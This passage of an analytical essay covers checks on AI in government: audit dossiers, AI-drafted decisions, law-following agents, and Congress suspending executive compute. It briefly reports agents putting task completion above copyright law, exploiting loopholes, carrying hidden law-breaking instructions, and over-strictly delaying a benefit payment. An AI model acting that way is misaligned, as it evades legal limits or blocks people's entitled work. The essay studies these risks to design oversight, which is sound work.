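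A staff budget that grows with the workload would be better. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees that help fund the reviewers of their products. Similarly, a government that filed 100 proposals could be required to fund 10,000 hours of examination. Critics worry that the drug fees make reviewers too eager to please the companies, so the government's money should go automatically to staff who answer only to the legislature. But the money would buy only staff time, and legislators and the public would still have 100 proposals to think about.

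### Giving the checking bodies AI

AI could also help the staff examine proposals faster, a use for which Caputo makes a detailed case. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that dates to the first federal railroad regulator in 1887. Government needs experts to manage complex technology, but courts and legislators then struggle to follow what the experts do. They check the agency's procedure instead of its conclusions, and each new procedural requirement makes government slower and harder to understand.

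Caputo thinks AI could make it practical to check the conclusions. Congressional staff could ask a model which assumptions drive a rule's cost estimate and how changing them would affect it. He thinks AI is most promising for large numbers of similar decisions, such as benefit claims. He sees the most danger in choices between competing values, where AI could make a political decision look technical.

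Caputo would also require a dossier on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would state what the system does, how well it performs for different groups, what its known weaknesses are, how much human review it gets and who is responsible for it. The dossier would become part of the record that courts examine, so challengers could use its gaps as evidence.

An agency would also have to give notice of significant changes to a model. Suppose a retrained model approves the same share of disability claims but gives less weight to work history and more to medical records. Applicants need to know, because they should now send different evidence. If an update in effect changed the rule itself, the agency would have to follow the procedure for amending a rule.

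In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system and passed an independent audit. Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

How well the audits work depends heavily on who appoints the auditors. Caputo suggests a mix of agency staff, inspectors general, GAO and a central reviewer, possibly in the White House budget office. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that inspectors general have already faced mass firings. A president could replace an auditor who objected to a system, and the courts would then defer to the replacement's approval. GAO is less exposed to this pressure because it works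 for Congress, though Caputo says it would need more technical capacity.

Caputo's evidence comes from history and legal doctrine rather than an experiment. He says he would be proved wrong if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then be one more layer of paperwork. His optimism rests partly on the premise that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it, though *Some First Principles* points out that some tasks are exceptions.

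### Officials who only approve

Niu fears that AI tools could leave officials with the right to decide but little real control. His example is imperial China, where the emperor had the final word but could not read everything. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached draft replies to reports, and the emperor could approve a draft more easily than write his own. A minister who relies on AI to find documents, summarize them and draft the decision could end up in the same position.

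Caputo recognizes part of this danger. He would monitor how often officials overrule an AI system, and whether they approve its recommendations too quickly to have read them. But he also wants to give overseers a simpler view of government and leave the complexity to auditors. Niu would keep a log of the documents a system found but did not use, so that officials could inspect what the simple view leaves out.

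To test his theory, Niu studied ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services improved by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. With only 80 observations, the estimate is very imprecise. Niu accepts that he cannot tell from his data whether better digital services prevent failures or hide them.

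The study also does not measure the effect of drafts and summaries, and neither do Niu's modern cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that helped to label innocent parents as fraudsters. Both cases show that automated errors can harm many people before a government responds, but the systems made claims about citizens rather than writing advice for ministers.

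An experiment could test Caputo's hopes against Niu's fears more directly. Researchers could give legislative aides a long record with a serious flaw in it, and give half of them an AI summary as well. The results would support Caputo if the aides with the summary found the flaw more often, and Niu if they found it less often but were just as confident.

Niu also recommends that every important AI draft come with the case against it, and that officials record why they rejected that case. During the compulsory pause, officials would have to ask for more evidence or explain their approval. Niu expects companies to avoid such pauses because they slow work, so governments would have to require them, for example when they buy AI. The main weakness is that officials could ask AI to write the explanation too. An agency could check by occasionally planting an error in a draft and seeing whether the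 official catches it.

Like the two chambers of a legislature, an agency and the bodies that check it should avoid relying on the same model.

### AI that refuses to act early

A government's own AI could also enforce a delay. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in sensitive government jobs refuse illegal orders. If the law required 60 days' notice before an agency ended its contracts, an AI agent told to send 5,000 termination letters on day 10 would refuse. The president could order people to send the letters instead, but they would take longer and some might refuse too.

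The proposal for law-following AI focuses on government because punishment after the fact restrains the state less than it restrains private actors. Legal immunities protect officials from many lawsuits, presidents can pardon crimes, and an AI agent does not fear prison. The proposal would therefore have agencies test AI agents before using them and reject any that score too low. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the proposal would give agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

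It is less clear who would interpret the law for these agents. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance to bribe the judge or hide evidence. However, some questions about presidential power never reach a court, and the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject those interpretations. They suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear any dispute whose ruling would change how every government agent behaves, because a single judge's mistake would spread across the country at once.

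These difficulties are a reason to write clear waiting periods. Judges disagreed about whether the government could lawfully shut down USAID, so an AI agent might have guessed wrong. It could much more easily determine whether 60 days had passed since a public notice.

The safeguard also fails if the White House can retrain the agent or replace it with a more obedient one. Someone outside the agency should therefore test each new version before use. Other systems could also reject agents that lack a valid certificate, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues raise too. For example, the Treasury's payment system could ignore instructions from an uncertified agent. These testers would need access to the training process as well, because a developer could hide an instruction to break the law in certain circumstances.

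Current AI seems better at understanding the law than at obeying it. An OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). But *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) introduced a test of whether agents respect US copyright law and found that they tend to put finishing the task first. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI could also exploit loopholes nobody has noticed. For example, an agent barred from closing an office before day 60 might cancel the office's electricity contract instead.

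O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that testing would slow the government's adoption of AI and make it less capable. They are optimistic that good design can avoid this but have not yet shown how. Strict obedience also has drawbacks. The workshop report points out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An agent that treated every minor rule as absolute could delay a disability payment because of a missing initial.

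### A fast way to stop payment

Some checks could work quickly after a government has begun to act. In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on democracy and AI, Fisher (2025) argues that Congress needs its own AI to oversee an automated executive. In the chapter *Rapid fire governance*, he proposes giving Congress AI and computing power equal to the executive's, with full access to the records of what the executive's AI does. If Congress found unconstitutional behavior, it could quickly suspend payment for the executive's computing.

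This would be hard to arrange under current law. Congress would normally need to pass a bill to stop the payments, and the president could veto it. Congress probably could not give the job to GAO either, because in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let GAO's head decide on budget cuts. Congress could instead fund the computing for three months at a time. Either chamber could then stop the money by refusing to renew it, but only at the end of each three-month period.

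An agency could avoid a funding cutoff by paying for computing in advance or buying its own machines. Congress may also be unwilling to cut off the money. If the same computers process disability benefits, a vote to stop an unlawful surveillance program would also stop people's payments, so members would probably keep renewing the funding. Separate budgets for different uses would make the threat of a cutoff more credible.

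Even then, members could discover a possible abuse in the morning and switch off the system that afternoon, before they understood what it did. A cutoff is safest where the agency can continue the work without AI for a few weeks. Fisher offers no evidence that Congress would use the power well, and presents the chapter's ideas as material for debate.

### What AI can speed up

Better AI would shorten some parts of Congress's deliberation much more than others. AI can already read a long bill, compare two versions and draft an amendment in minutes. Drafting calls for more caution than reading or comparing, for the same reason that caution is needed when agencies let AI write their justifications. A legislator could let AI check the cross-references but write the argument for the bill without it.

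Changing someone's mind can also be quick. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average after one short conversation, and the effect lasted at least two months. People can do this without AI. Broockman and Kalla's *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) found that a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser reduced prejudice for at least three months.

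AI may also help groups agree. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that wrote statements meant to reflect a small group's shared views. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

These studies are evidence that persuasion doesn't always take weeks. But the participants had little to lose by changing their minds. A senator who does so may have to explain it to party leaders, donors and voters, and may wait to see whether colleagues will do the same, all of which takes longer than one conversation.

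Organizing probably takes longer still. The groups whose lawsuit led a judge to lift the freeze on foreign aid waited three weeks before suing. AI could have drafted their complaint in an afternoon, but they still had to find out what the freeze meant for them and decide whether to sue their main funder. People who have never worked together may need longer, because they first have to find and trust each other.

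Fisher expects AI to handle the logistics of millions of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss a policy and recommend what to do. The 99 members of Ireland's assembly on abortion met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and in May 2018 the country voted to lift its constitutional ban. AI could have prepared the briefing papers faster and summarized the discussions overnight, but the breaks between weekends gave members time to think, and the long gap before the referendum gave other voters time to talk about the issue.

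It is unclear how much those gaps mattered, because the assembly's members had both many hours of discussion and several months to think. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning some assemblies to meet on ten consecutive days and others on five weekends over five months, with the same materials. If both groups did equally well, governments could safely compress more of the process.

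Until there is better evidence, legislators should shorten a waiting period only by the time AI saves. If reading a proposal takes 25 days of a 60-day wait and AI cuts this to five, the law could reduce the wait to 40 days. Cutting the wait to 12 days because reading is five times as fast would also take away most of the time people need to organize and persuade each other.
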